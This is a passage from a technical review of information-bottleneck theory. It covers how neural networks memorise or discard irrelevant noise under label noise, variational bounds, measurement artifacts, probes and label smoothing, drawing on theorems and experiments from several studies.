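The network in the analysis has one trained layer of filters. The activation function is max(0, z)^q with q > 2, and gradient descent starts from small random weights. At every step, each filter is the sum of its starting value, a multiple of μ and a multiple of each training noise vector. The multiples measure how much the filter has learned from the signal and how much it has memorised. The outcome depends on the signal-to-noise ratio, SNR = ‖μ‖/(σ√d). Up to logarithmic factors:

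- If n × SNR^q is large, the filters learn the signal and memorise almost nothing. The test loss becomes small along with the training loss.
- If n × SNR^q is small, the filters memorise the noise and barely learn the signal. The training loss still becomes small, but the test loss does not.

The condition compares the time needed to learn the signal with the time needed to memorise the noise. All n examples push the filters towards the signal, but only one pushes them towards any given noise vector. Learning the signal takes time proportional to 1/‖μ‖^q, and memorising the noise takes time proportional to n/(σ√d)^q, so the ratio of the second time to the first is n × SNR^q. Once the faster process has fitted the labels, little gradient remains for the slower one. With q = 3 and SNR = 0.1, the two times are equal at about 1,000 examples, ignoring constants. The theorem requires a very large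 d, which for q = 3 must grow at least as fast as n⁴ times the fourth power of the number of filters.

The labels in that model have no errors, so the network can fit them without the noise patch. In *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer ReLU Convolutional Neural Networks*, Kou, Chen and colleagues (2023) flipped each label with a small probability p and used ordinary rectified linear units. In a mislabelled example, the signal patch matches the true label rather than the recorded one, so the network can fit the recorded label only through the noise. They proved that gradient descent nevertheless brings the training loss close to zero. If n‖μ‖⁴ is at least a certain constant times σ⁴d, the test error is at most p plus a term that shrinks exponentially as n‖μ‖⁴/(σ⁴d) grows. If n‖μ‖⁴ is below a smaller multiple of σ⁴d, the test error is at least p + 0.1.

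No classifier can have an error below p on labels with this much noise. In the first case, the network has memorised labels through N but still predicts almost as well as possible, because the noise in a new input is nearly perpendicular to everything it memorised. A low test error is therefore not evidence that a network ignores N.

Memorised noise is more harmful if it recurs in test inputs. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) analyses almost the same network when n × SNR² is neither very large nor very small. In a first stage, the network learns mainly the signal and predicts the true class of every training example, even the mislabelled ones. In a second stage, as the loss approaches zero, noise outweighs signal for a constant fraction of the mislabelled examples, and the network adopts their wrong labels. Each test input in this analysis contains a noise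 vector from the training set plus some fresh noise, to imitate spurious features that occur in both sets. Memorised associations can therefore mislead the network, and its test error after the second stage is at least half the smaller of the two label-flipping rates.

The two-stage account supports early stopping, which ends training before the network memorises much. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, found that large image networks may not benefit from it. They trained networks to separate 2,800 cats from 2,800 dogs in CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, and added 1,400 cars labelled "cat" or "dog" at random. In smaller or shallower networks, the error on new cats and dogs eventually rose as the network fitted the cars. In larger and deeper convolutional networks, this error was lowest after the network had fitted every car's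 random label. Replacing the cars with randomly labelled cats and dogs gave qualitatively the same result.

Boncoraglio and Zdeborová also analysed kernel methods, which predict from a fixed measure of similarity between inputs. In high dimensions, the kernel behaves like the sum of a linear part, which learns the shared rule, and a part that makes each training input similar only to itself. The second part can fit a random label with little effect on predictions for other inputs. At one balance between the two parts, training until every label is fitted gives a lower test error than stopping any earlier. They do not explain how deep networks arrive at something similar.

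### From information in activations to information in weights

Achille and Soatto moved the penalty from Z to the network's weights w, where memorisation does have a cost. They split the expected training loss into four terms:

- the uncertainty about the labels that would remain even if the true distribution were known,
- whatever the weights have failed to learn about that distribution,
- the loss from using the weights' information inefficiently,
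- minus the information about the training labels that the weights hold beyond what the true distribution explains.

The last term has a negative sign, so a network can lower its training loss by memorising. Adding the term back would remove the incentive, but it is too hard to compute. Achille and Soatto instead penalise a larger quantity, the total information I(w;D) that the weights hold about the training set D:

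training loss + β I(w;D).

This has the form of the bottleneck objective but compresses the information stored in the weights. The amount they must store about the true distribution stays bounded as the training set grows, whereas memorisation adds more with every example. With ten classes and random labels, storing one label takes ln 10 ≈ 2.30 nats and lowers the training loss by the same amount. Memorisation should therefore lower the objective when β is below 1 and raise it when β is above 1.

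They tested this by training a small version of AlexNet, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with random labels. Training adjusted the amount of random noise on each weight, and this gave an upper bound on I(w;D), since noisier weights hold less information. The network fitted the random labels at low β but not at high β, and the switch occurred near β = 1 for training sets of various sizes. Two other architectures, trained on 10,000 random labels, also switched sharply at similar values. With real labels, the network fitted the data without much overfitting over a wide range of β above 1.

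A second experiment used 30,000 images, with β fixed at 0.1 and a growing share of the labels randomised. With completely random labels, the weights held about 3 nats more per image than with real labels, which is close to the 2.30 nats that a label contains. Only such differences are meaningful, because the upper bound includes an arbitrary constant.

For a single layer with this kind of noise, and with some approximations, Achille and Soatto also prove that reducing the information in the weights lowers an upper bound on I(Z;X). This bound limits how much information Z can hold about N.

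### Bottleneck methods trained on wrong labels

In *Is the Information Bottleneck Robust Enough?*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025; published at AAAI 2026) tested how label noise affects existing bottleneck methods. For images, they used the variational bottleneck of Alemi and colleagues and several variants. They trained the methods either on labels from human annotators with known error rates or on correct labels with a share replaced at random.

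They also proposed LaT-IB, a method with two encoders, one for information about correct labels and one for information about wrong labels. After a warm-up, the method treats an example as correctly labelled if the first encoder predicts it well and both encoders represent it similarly. It treats examples with the opposite pattern as mislabelled. A final stage trains both encoders with a compression penalty and a penalty on the information they share given the label.

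The table gives percent accuracy on CIFAR-10. ProMix is an existing method for cleaning labels, and the robust loss replaces cross-entropy and is less sensitive to wrong labels.

| Method | Human labels, 9% wrong | Human labels, 40% wrong | 50% of labels replaced at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variational bottleneck | 86.1 | 73.8 | 72.6 |
| Variational bottleneck, robust loss | 85.7 | 78.9 | 84.8 |
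| ProMix, then variational bottleneck | 92.4 | 91.2 | 92.4 |
| LaT-IB | 94.2 | 88.0 | 91.1 |

Cleaning the labels first worked better in the two noisier settings. This seems to conflict with a theorem in the study that cleaning before compression is inferior to a single combined model. But the theorem's lower bound on the disagreement between the two approaches is positive only if more than one bit of uncertainty about the cleaned label remains given the input. If the cleaning step gives each input a definite label, no uncertainty remains, and the bound doesn't establish any disagreement.

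The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the new objective, since LaT-IB also mixes images as data augmentation and gradually replaces training labels with its own predictions. Accuracy also doesn't measure how much of any particular N the representations kept. Huang and colleagues found more direct evidence of memorisation when they trained a bottleneck method for graphs to classify scientific papers in a citation network with 40% of the labels wrong. Its test accuracy fell from 69.5% after 20 passes through the data to 55.1% after 100, as it gradually fitted the wrong labels.

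The study's most extreme failure has a different cause. In a preliminary test with half the CIFAR-10 labels replaced at random, an ordinary network reached 79.4%, while the variational bottleneck with β = 0.01 scored 10.0%, no better than random guessing among ten classes. (The 72.6% in the table is for the same noise level but comes from the study's broader comparison.) A network that had memorised wrong labels would normally still do better than chance, so a score of exactly 10% suggests that Z held no information about the image.

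The collapse at β = 0.01 must come from how the method approximates the objective or searches for its minimum. Under the exact objective, storing the true class scores better than a constant representation at any β below 0.27, because it takes log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits and provides about 0.90 bits about the noisy label.

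## When training only approximates the objective

Even with unlimited data, training rarely reaches the lowest possible score. The search may stop early, the network may be unable to represent the best encoder, and the loss may only approximate H(Y|Z) + β I(Z;X). Ordinary training has no compression term. The proof that the optimum drops N doesn't cover these cases, but a small extension bounds how much of N a near-optimal encoder can keep.

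### A bound for near-optimal encoders

Suppose an encoder's score is within δ of the lowest score that any encoder can reach. By the averaging argument, the score is also at least β I(Z;N|S) above that minimum, so

I(Z;N|S) ≤ δ/β.

If N is independent of S, the same limit applies to I(Z;N).

Like the bound for finite samples, this one is weak when β is small. In the four-bit picture at β = 0.001, keeping only the shape gives an objective of 0.470 bits and keeping the whole picture gives 0.473, so keeping all three background bits raises the objective by only 0.003 bits. The bound allows exactly three bits at that distance from the optimum, so no tighter general bound is possible. An encoder that ignores the background but records the wrong shape in one picture out of 840 does equally badly.

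To guarantee that Z keeps at most 0.1 bits of the background at this β, training would have to come within 0.0001 bits of the optimum. Sampling error makes this even harder. Z is nearly sufficient only when β is small, so δ has to shrink faster than β for a trained encoder to approach a minimal sufficient representation.

### The variational information bottleneck

Alemi and colleagues used upper bounds on both terms of the objective because the exact terms depend on the distribution of codes over all possible images, p(z), and on the true label probabilities, p(y|z).

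Their encoder is a network that takes an image x and outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each of 256 dimensions. It then computes

z = μ(x) + σ(x) ε,

where ε is fresh standard normal noise. All the randomness comes from ε, which doesn't depend on the network's weights, so gradient descent can adjust μ and σ in the usual way.

A second network, the decoder q(y|z), estimates the label probabilities from z. Its average loss, −log q(y|z), is never below H(Y|Z).

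For the compression term, Alemi and colleagues chose a fixed reference distribution r(z), a standard normal in every dimension. The penalty is the average divergence of the encoder's output from this reference, which splits into two parts:

E[KL(p(z|x) ‖ r(z))] = I(Z;X) + KL(p(z) ‖ r(z)).

The last term cannot be negative, so the penalty is at least I(Z;X). It also has a simple formula for a Gaussian encoder. Each dimension contributes ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²) nats. The full training loss is

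E[−log q(y|z)] + β E[KL(p(z|x) ‖ r(z))].

The penalty can be far higher than the information Z actually holds. Suppose the encoder stores the shape in one dimension, with mean m for circles, −m for squares and the same standard deviation σ for both. If m = aσ, the smallest penalty over all choices of scale is ½ log₂(1 + a²) bits. At a = 3, the sign of z identifies the shape 99.9% of the time and Z holds just under one bit, but the penalty is 1.66 bits. At a = 10, the penalty is 3.33 bits, though Z still holds no more than one bit.

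A low variational loss guarantees a low true score, because both replacements are upper bounds. The δ/β bound therefore holds if δ is the distance from the variational loss to the true optimum. This distance includes β times the gap in the penalty, so dividing by β leaves the whole gap in the bound. At a = 3, the bound still allows the representation to keep about two thirds of a bit of information about the background, however small β is.

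### Dropping N from a variational encoder

Two questions remain: can an encoder drop N without increasing the variational loss, and does minimising that loss force it to drop N? The answers below are derived from the formula for the loss, not from experiments. They assume that N is conditionally irrelevant and that the encoder can assign any mean and standard deviation to any input.

Averaging doesn't work directly here, because an average of several different Gaussians is generally not a Gaussian. Copying does. With the decoder and reference held fixed, the loss is an average of separate costs, one for each combination of s and n:

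c(s,n) = E[−log q(Y|Z) | s,n] + β KL(p(z|s,n) ‖ r(z)).

For each shape s, we can take the background with the lowest loss and give every picture of that shape the encoder output for that background. Conditional irrelevance means all these pictures have the same label probabilities, so they all now have that lowest loss. The new encoder is still Gaussian, works with the same decoder and ignores N. Dropping N therefore never increases the overall loss.

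Discarding the background doesn't necessarily reduce the loss, because an encoder that keeps some information about it may tie with one that keeps none. For example, an encoder with a one-dimensional code z might give squares a mean μ of 0, and circles a mean three standard deviations above zero on light backgrounds and three below on dark ones. If the decoder treats z and −z alike, this encoder has the same loss as one that puts all circles on the positive side, since the penalty depends on μ only through μ². If half the backgrounds are light, the sign adds about 0.5 bits of information about the background given the shape.

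The exact objective would add a penalty of about 0.5β for using both signs. The variational loss adds none, because using both signs also brings p(z) closer to the reference r(z), so KL(p(z) ‖ r(z)) falls by as much as I(Z;X) rises.

This example shows only what the loss allows for a given decoder. A different decoder could separate circles from squares equally well with means 1.5 standard deviations on either side of zero, which would halve the average of μ². Joint training would favour those means if the optimiser reached them.

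In their experiments on handwritten digits, Alemi and colleagues used a logistic regression decoder, which rules out such ties. It computes a linear score for each digit and converts the scores to probabilities. With this decoder, each input's loss is a strictly convex function of μ and σ. If the means or standard deviations for one shape differ across backgrounds, replacing them with their averages therefore lowers the loss. The reduction is at least β/2 times the variance of the means across backgrounds, in nats. An encoder at the exact minimum must therefore ignore N, and for an encoder within δ of the minimum, this variance is at most 2δ/β. As before, the bound loosens as β shrinks.

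Later methods replaced the fixed reference. If the reference matched p(z) exactly, the penalty would equal I(Z;X), and storing the background in the sign would increase it. *Unpacking Information Bottlenecks* (2020) describes a variant by Fischer, the Conditional Entropy Bottleneck, that does not constrain p(z) to a unit Gaussian, and suggests that this flexibility may explain its better results.

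Ning, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Refining the Information Bottleneck via Adversarial Information Separation*, criticise the penalty for applying equally to every dimension. They argue that a tight bottleneck removes subtle but useful features along with the noise, while a loose one lets noise through. The exact objective also penalises every bit equally, but a small enough β would keep the subtle features and still exclude a conditionally irrelevant N. In approximate training, lowering β to protect those features also weakens the guarantee that N is excluded, which fits the trade-off they describe.

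Their alternative has two encoders, one for features relevant to the task and one for noise. A third network is trained to distinguish matched pairs of codes from shuffled pairs, and the encoders are trained to prevent this, which pushes the two codes towards independence. On unseen cement formulations, the method reached an R² of 0.897, better than competing methods. But R² measures prediction accuracy, not how much noise the first code still contains.

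### Infinite information in deterministic networks

The variational encoder adds noise to Z, which keeps I(Z;X) finite. Most networks don't add noise, so if the input is continuous, the exact value of Z can contain infinite information about it.

For example, let S and N be the brightness of the shape and of the background, two independent continuous quantities. The representations Z = S, Z = (S,N) and Z = S + 0.001N all have infinite I(Z;X), though only the first discards N. Minimality can't rank them, because it compares values of I(Z;X). The averaging argument also fails, since its third premise requires I(Z;X) to be finite. The narrower quantity I(Z;N|S) still distinguishes the first representation, for which it is zero, from the other two, for which it is infinite.

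Amjad and Geiger (2018) proved in *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle* that if part of the input's distribution has a continuous density, I(Z;X) is infinite for almost every choice of weights in networks with tanh, sigmoid or leaky rectified linear units. Ordinary rectified linear units and step functions are exceptions, because they can map whole ranges of inputs to the same value.

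Treating the training set as the whole distribution makes I(Z;X) finite but hardly more useful. A network that gives each of 10,000 different images a different code has I(Z;X) = log₂ 10,000 ≈ 13.3 bits, even if the codes contain only a faint trace of the background. The value changes only when two images start or stop sharing a code. Amjad and Geiger point out that the gradient of the objective is therefore zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent cannot minimise it.

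To get a finite and changing number, researchers sort activations into bins or add noise to them before the calculation. Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, stress that such bins and noise are part of the analysis and not of the network. Suppose a hidden unit has the value vN, where N is standard normal and v is a weight. If the analyst adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation τ, the unit's information about N is ½ log₂(1 + v²/τ²) bits:

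| Weight on N | τ = 1 | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 3.33 | 6.64 |
| 0.1 | 0.007 | 0.5 | 3.33 |
| 0.01 | 0.00007 | 0.007 | 0.5 |

The same unit, with weight 0.1, seems to have discarded N at τ = 1 but to hold more than three bits of information about it at τ = 0.01.

Saxe and colleagues consider a linear network with one hidden unit. Dividing the first weight by a constant and multiplying the second by the same constant leaves every output unchanged but changes the measured information in the hidden unit.

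Binning causes the same problem. Saxe and colleagues passed a normally distributed input through one tanh unit and sorted its activity into 30 equal bins between −1 and 1. As the input weight grew, the measured information first rose and then fell to about one bit, because nearly all activities ended up in the two outermost bins. The information kept rising when the bins were narrower near −1 and 1. They also trained tanh networks on Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's 4,096-input task. The measured compression in most layers disappeared when they changed the bins in this way. At full machine precision, the measured information in most layers stayed at 12 bits, the entropy of the input.

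*On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (Geiger, 2020) reviewed such measurements and concluded that the compression they show is often geometric, meaning that codes shrink or cluster. A geometric measure can still be informative about N. If changing the background moves Z much less than changing the shape does, a later layer with some noise of its own may be unable to use the background. But this depends on distances relative to a chosen scale, and small distances don't imply that I(Z;N|S) is small.

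Networks whose units are either on or off avoid the infinite values. *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* (2026) uses the fact that I(Z;X) then equals the entropy of Z, which is finite. Estimating that entropy is still difficult. In a test with 1,000 samples of random binary codes, the estimate began to fall below the true entropy at about eight units. It levelled off at log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10 bits, while the true entropy kept growing as units were added.

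Dubois and colleagues instead count only the information that a chosen family of decoders can use. Their label term is H(Y) minus the lowest average loss that any decoder in the family achieves. The variational bottleneck uses the same quantity as a lower bound on I(Z;Y), but they regard it as the right criterion, not an approximation. Their compression term measures how well the same decoders can predict arbitrary labels assigned to examples within one class. If it is zero, no decoder in the family can use N to tell examples of the same class apart. A more powerful decoder might still recover N, so the representation has not necessarily discarded it.

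### Labels that the input determines

Different problems arise when every input has exactly one correct label. Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018), in *Caveats for Information Bottleneck in Deterministic Scenarios*, studied the trade-off curve, which gives the largest possible I(Z;Y) for each limit r on I(Z;X). With such labels, the curve consists of two straight lines:

largest I(Z;Y) = min(r, H(Y)).

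The curve rises one bit for every bit stored until it reaches H(Y), then stays flat. For every β between 0 and 1, the optimum is a copy of the label, which sits at the corner of the curve, so varying β doesn't produce intermediate amounts of compression.

Every point on the rising line has a trivial solution, in which the encoder copies the label with some probability and otherwise sends a fixed symbol. Kolchinsky and colleagues contrast this with what a user might want for a dataset of a thousand kinds of objects, such as a code that merges border collies with golden retrievers but keeps both apart from teapots. The trivial encoder instead drops the label at random, and the objective does not favor the meaningful grouping over it.

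Every solution on the rising line, including the trivial ones, discards an independent background, because I(Z;X) = I(Z;Y) there and Z therefore holds no information about the input beyond what it holds about the label. On the flat line, Z can hold up to r − H(Y) bits of any other information about the input. If the annotator of the four-bit picture makes no mistakes and the limit is three bits, an encoder can keep the shape and two bits of background and still be optimal. A limit on I(Z;X) therefore forces the encoder to discard the background only if the limit is tight, while a penalty per bit does so at any positive β.

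Kolchinsky and colleagues propose penalising the square of I(Z;X) to reach the intermediate points. The averaging argument still holds with this penalty, because removing N reduces I(Z;X) and hence its square.

They also show that the results hold approximately when the labels are nearly determined. If the joint distribution of X and Y differs from a deterministic one by a total of ε, summed over all combinations of input and label, the optimal Z satisfies

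I(Z;X) ≤ H(Y) + γ/β, with γ = −3ε log ε + 5ε log |Y|.

With two labels and 1% labelling errors, ε is 0.02 and γ is about 0.44 bits. At β = 0.01, the bound allows 44 bits beyond H(Y), but the whole picture contains only four bits and its optimal encoding at most one. Like the δ/β bound, this bound becomes uninformative when β is small, but the exact optimum still does not depend on a conditionally irrelevant N.

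Kolchinsky and colleagues tested the theory on the MNIST digits with a two-unit bottleneck. The network itself added Gaussian noise to these units, so I(Z;X) was finite without any choice by an analyst. They estimated I(Z;X) from the distances between the codes of different images rather than from a fixed reference distribution. For each β, they trained the network 20 times and kept the run with the best objective value.

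With β = 0, the bottleneck carried about 8 nats of information about the image. As soon as β was positive, the codes collapsed into ten compact clusters and I(Z;X) fell to about 2.3 nats, just enough to identify the digit. The estimate of I(Z;X) is an upper bound, so the codes for the training images could carry almost no information beyond the digit. Approximate training can therefore come close to the ideal, at least in a small network with a very narrow bottleneck. The approximation had a visible effect at larger β, where the codes collapsed to a single point at about β = 0.45, whereas the exact theory predicts β = 1.

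### Training without a compression term

Ordinary classifiers minimise only the prediction loss, as in the run with β = 0. Kolchinsky and colleagues point out that if such a network makes no errors on its training data, every layer must contain all the label information, because later layers cannot recover what an earlier one has lost. All the layers then lie on the flat part of the curve, where accuracy does not limit how much of N they hold.

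A linear layer shows why training may leave N in place. Let the hidden units be Z = As + bn, where n is a single irrelevant input with mean 0 and variance 1, independent of the signal s and the label y. The vector b contains the weights from n to the hidden units. With output weights a, the prediction is a·Z, and the expected squared error over the whole population is

E(y − a·As)² + (a·b)².

The gradient with respect to b is 2(a·b)a. As long as n affects the output, a·b is not zero and gradient descent moves it toward zero. This fits Saxe and colleagues' finding that a linear network lost information about irrelevant inputs during training. Once a·b reaches zero, the gradient is also zero, however large b is.

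For instance, two hidden units can hold s + n and s − n. The prediction uses half their sum, which is s, so n doesn't affect it and the loss is the same as if both units held s alone. But n can still be recovered exactly from the representation, as half the difference between the two units.

Training changes b only along the direction of a. In a layer with 100 hidden units and fixed output weights, it therefore changes only one of 100 directions, and on average 99% of the squared length of a random initial b remains. When the output weights also learn, their direction changes, so training can reach other directions. The end point is the same for other smooth losses. If n has no net effect on the output, the loss gradient at the output is independent of n, and its average effect on b is zero.

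Weight decay changes this by adding a penalty on the squares of the weights, which is (λ/2)‖b‖² for this part of the network. The combined loss is then lowest when b is zero. Each training step also multiplies b by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, the part of b that has no effect on the output halves about every 13,900 steps. Weight decay shrinks the weights on s too, but the gradient of the prediction error counteracts this.

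After a finite number of steps, however, b is small but not zero. A network without noise would still determine n exactly. Whether an analyst finds that the network has dropped n depends on the noise or bins, as in the table above.

Weight decay can also have the opposite effect on a component that is conditionally irrelevant but correlated with the signal. Let S and N have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.9, and let the label equal S. Without weight decay, the mean squared error of a linear predictor wS + vN is smallest at w = 1 and v = 0. Adding a penalty of 0.1(w² + v²) moves the minimum to w = 0.725 and v = 0.225, because two moderate weights have a smaller sum of squares than one large weight. The predictor then uses N, which the exact bottleneck would ignore.

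In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2026) analysed the wider question of how far a network's function determines its representation. They found that in two-layer linear networks, robustness to parameter noise forces the representation to be task-specific, but neither low generalisation error nor robustness to input noise does.

The linear layer above suggests why. If a·b = 0, extra noise in n cancels at the output just as n does, so it puts no pressure on b. But adding independent noise with variance τ² to each output weight raises the expected squared error by

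τ² E‖Z‖² = τ² (E‖As‖² + ‖b‖²).

The cancellation between units no longer protects the background, and the last term penalises b in the same way as weight decay.

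## What trained networks are found to keep

Researchers have to test whether Z still contains N, because inspecting a network's weights rarely shows it. The tests measure different things, so a network can seem to keep N on one test and drop it on another.

### Probes, reconstructions and shuffling

The most common test is a probe. Researchers freeze the network, record Z for many inputs, and train a second, usually small, model to predict N from Z. If the probe beats chance on new inputs, Z contains information about N. For example, if N is 0 or 1 with equal probability and the probe is right 90% of the time, I(Z;N) is at least 1 − h(0.1) ≈ 0.531 bits.

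If N is correlated with S, a probe can predict N using only what Z contains about S. For example, it can predict "grass" because Z encodes "cow". If N is independent of S, then I(Z;N|S) is at least I(Z;N), so a successful probe shows that the encoder uses N. A failed probe is weaker evidence, because a different probe might succeed.

In a reconstruction test, researchers train a model to reconstruct an input image from Z. If the original background reappears, Z contains information about it. The model may instead produce a plausible but different background, which it has filled in using patterns it learned in training.

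Marty and colleagues tested a network on coloured digits by shuffling N among the test inputs while keeping S in place. This shows whether the network uses N, meaning that N affects its output.

A component can be decodable without being used, and used without being decodable:

| Representation | Can a probe recover N? | Does shuffling N change the output? |
|---|---|---|
| The shape alone | No | No |
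| Two units, s + n and s − n, which the output averages | Yes | No |
| Whether the lamp is on, with N the second switch | No | Yes |
| The ground, in a network that names the animal from it | Yes | Yes |

Chandrasekhar and Melnyk (2026) explain in *Loss-Invariant Projections as Passive Probes of Learned Representations* that the second row can occur in any network that ends in a linear layer. Such a layer multiplies the last representation h by a matrix W. Part of h lies in the null space of W, the set of directions that W maps to zero, so it affects neither the output nor the loss. In one of their image classifiers, h has 192 dimensions and W produces 100 class scores, so at least 92 dimensions have no effect on the output. A probe can find information in these dimensions that a shuffling test can't detect. Chandrasekhar and Melnyk point out that these dimensions aren't guaranteed to contain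 anything useful.

### Networks trained with a penalty

Experiments can show how close approximate training comes to the optimum described by the averaging argument, but they can't confirm or refute the argument itself, because it is a proof. The narrow network of Kolchinsky and colleagues has come closest so far. Its codes collapsed into ten clusters, one per digit, but the experiment didn't single out a particular N.

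Achille and Soatto placed ten small squares at random positions over each MNIST digit. The pattern of squares is N. They trained a classifier at each of several values of β and used its last convolutional layer before classification as Z. As in their random-label experiments, they penalized the information in the weights, which limits I(Z;X) only indirectly.

Achille and Soatto estimated I(Z;N) by training another network to distinguish matched pairs, in which Z and the pattern come from the same picture, from mismatched ones. If D is the probability this network assigns to a mismatch, the average of log[(1 − D)/D] over matched pairs estimates I(Z;N). The estimate would be exact if the network were a perfect discriminator, but they note that the estimate's quality is not guaranteed in practice.

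Reducing the information in the weights lowered the estimated I(Z;N), while the information about the digit stayed constant. We would expect this from the theory. The ten 4 × 4 squares on each image might not be completely irrelevant, because a square over a crucial stroke makes the digit less certain. But they cover at most 160 of the 784 pixels, so they probably make few digits ambiguous, and an optimal Z would need to contain very little information about them.

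In their second experiment, they reconstructed faces from CelebA, a dataset of photographs each labeled with 40 yes-or-no attributes. They trained a classifier to predict all 40 from 32 × 32 pixel images, again at several values of β. They then trained a second network to generate an image from Z. Its loss rewarded images that looked like real faces and whose own representation matched Z, but did not directly require the pixels to match the original.

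At small β, the generated image was close to the original, including the background. At larger β, hair colour, sex and expression still matched, but the background and hairstyle differed. Z in this classifier has 8 × 8 × 96 = 6,144 dimensions, twice the image's 3,072, so the loss of the background can't be due to Z having too few dimensions.

The faces are a less exact test than the squares. Backgrounds in real photographs may be correlated with the attributes, and some of the 40 attributes, such as bangs and wavy hair, describe the hairstyle. The comparison is also visual. If a generated image has a new background, the generator could match Z fairly well without the original one, but Z could still contain a faint trace of the original.

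### Label smoothing

Kudo studied label smoothing, a common training technique that isn't usually described as a bottleneck. It replaces each label with a mixture of that label and a uniform distribution over all classes. With ten classes and a smoothing strength α of 0.1, the network learns to give 91% probability to the recorded label and 1% to each of the others.

The analysis takes the representation T to be a class drawn at random from the network's output probabilities. If no input has two different labels and the network is flexible enough, minimising the smoothed loss makes T depend on the input only through the label, so I(T;X) equals I(T;Y) on the training sample. With ten equally common classes, both are log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits without smoothing and about 2.60 bits at α = 0.1.

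Ordinary cross-entropy is the case α = 0, so even without smoothing the optimal output contains nothing about the training images beyond their labels. This doesn't constrain the earlier layers, since a network can keep N in its hidden units and cancel it at the output. Kudo acknowledges that compressing the output doesn't imply compressing the internal representation, and tests the internal representation by experiment.

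The first experiment used CIFAR-10 photographs partly covered by randomly chosen MNIST digits, which served as the nuisance. Kudo trained a 56-layer network to classify the photographs, then trained a new model to recognise the digit from the activations just before the final layer. Training didn't include weight decay, which could have removed unused information by itself. Over five trials, label smoothing made the new model substantially worse at recognising the digit but didn't significantly improve accuracy on the photographs.

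The second experiment used images with a redundant component. Each image contained one complete MNIST digit and 12 randomly cropped pieces of it. The pieces give information about the label, but they add nothing once the complete digit is known. A probe's results would be hard to interpret here because any representation of the digit also gives information about its pieces, so Kudo instead used Grad-CAM, which highlights the image regions that most influence a class score.

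With ordinary training, the highlighted regions included the cropped pieces. With smoothing at α = 0.1, they covered only the complete digit. The two networks had almost the same accuracy (97.99% without smoothing and 98.05% with it), so accuracy alone would not have revealed the difference.

The digit 1 was an exception. Its maps covered much of the picture, and smoothing made the effect stronger. Kudo suggests that a straight line could be a complete 1 or a piece of a 1 or a 7, so the network has to check that there are no curves anywhere in the picture. If so, the pieces are relevant to that decision. They add nothing for someone who already knows which strokes form the complete digit, but the picture doesn't always show which ones do.

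Kudo's results are evidence that a regulariser can reduce the information hidden layers carry about N. They don't follow from the averaging argument, because the loss compressed a different representation, not the hidden layers.

### Small networks trained without a penalty

The proof assumes a compression term, so a network trained without one can keep N without contradicting the proof.

An early experiment by Saxe and colleagues, first published in 2018, tests this question closely. They generated labels with a linear rule that used only 30 of 100 inputs, then trained a linear network with hidden units on the data. The other 70 inputs were independent of those 30 and of the label, so they met the definition of an independent nuisance.

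The hidden layer's information about the 70 irrelevant inputs rose at first and then fell. It fell while the network was still learning from the relevant inputs, not in a separate later phase. Total information about the input showed no compression phase, because the gain in relevant information hid the loss. A study that tracked only I(Z;X) would have missed the change. (The figures assume noise that Saxe and colleagues added for the analysis.)

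A fall in I(Z;N) doesn't necessarily mean that the network has reduced its weights on N. Suppose a hidden unit holds ws + vn and the analyst adds noise, with s, n and the noise all independent and normal with variance 1. Then

I(Z;N) = ½ log₂(1 + v²/(w² + 1)).

With v = 1, this is 0.5 bits at w = 0 but 0.069 bits at w = 3, because the growing signal masks n. If the signal is known, the information about n, I(Z;N|S), is 0.5 bits in both cases. Some of the decline in Saxe and colleagues' experiment could come from this masking, in addition to the gradient removing unhelpful weights.

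Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, compared image networks before and after training. In one dataset, every image showed an object with one of ten shapes, one of ten textures and one of ten colours. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 to classify one of these features while the other two varied independently of it. They then trained linear probes to predict all three features from the frozen activations.

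Even in untrained networks, probes recovered every feature from the upper layers with accuracy well above chance. They decoded colour perfectly from AlexNet's last convolutional layer. In a second dataset, which showed large letters made of small copies of another letter, probes on the same layer identified each letter more than 60% of the time, against 4.3% by chance.

Training made the target feature easier to decode and the other features harder, but the others could still be decoded above chance (14.3% for the coloured shapes). They were easiest to decode from the last convolutional layer and became harder in later layers. A probe that succeeds on a trained network may therefore be finding information that was there before training and that training only partly removed.

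Hermann and Lampinen also trained networks on data in which two features each predicted the label perfectly. The networks favoured colour over shape and shape over texture, which matched how easily each feature could be decoded before training. The less favoured feature sometimes became harder to decode than in an untrained network, even though it was enough to predict the label by itself. The starting weights and the architecture seem to have determined which feature the networks favoured, much as the architecture did with the stars and moons.

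When one feature predicted the label perfectly and a second was only correlated with it, the networks' representation of the second feature stayed roughly constant until the correlation became quite high. An exactly optimal information-bottleneck representation would ignore the second feature at any correlation below 100%.

### A property held constant and a property varied at random

Researchers have often treated a successful probe for a property in a language model as evidence that the model needs that property. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested this assumption with natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

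One set of networks was trained on 69,652 sentence pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Since tense was the same in every pair, it couldn't help a network tell the three answers apart. Another set was trained on an equally large sample with mixed tenses. A probe then classified new sentences as past or present tense, with verbs that had not appeared in the probe's own training data.

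For one type of network, the probe identified tense correctly 82.8% of the time after training on past-tense pairs and 82.9% after training on mixed tenses, where chance was 50%. Results for the grammatical number of the subject and the object were similar, so probe accuracy barely depended on whether the property was useful for the task.

Much of the information came from pretrained word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words, learned earlier from other text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random embeddings and trained on the full dataset, the probe's accuracy on tense fell to 61.4%. In the controlled comparison with random embeddings, accuracy was 63.1% after past-tense training and 63.8% after mixed training.

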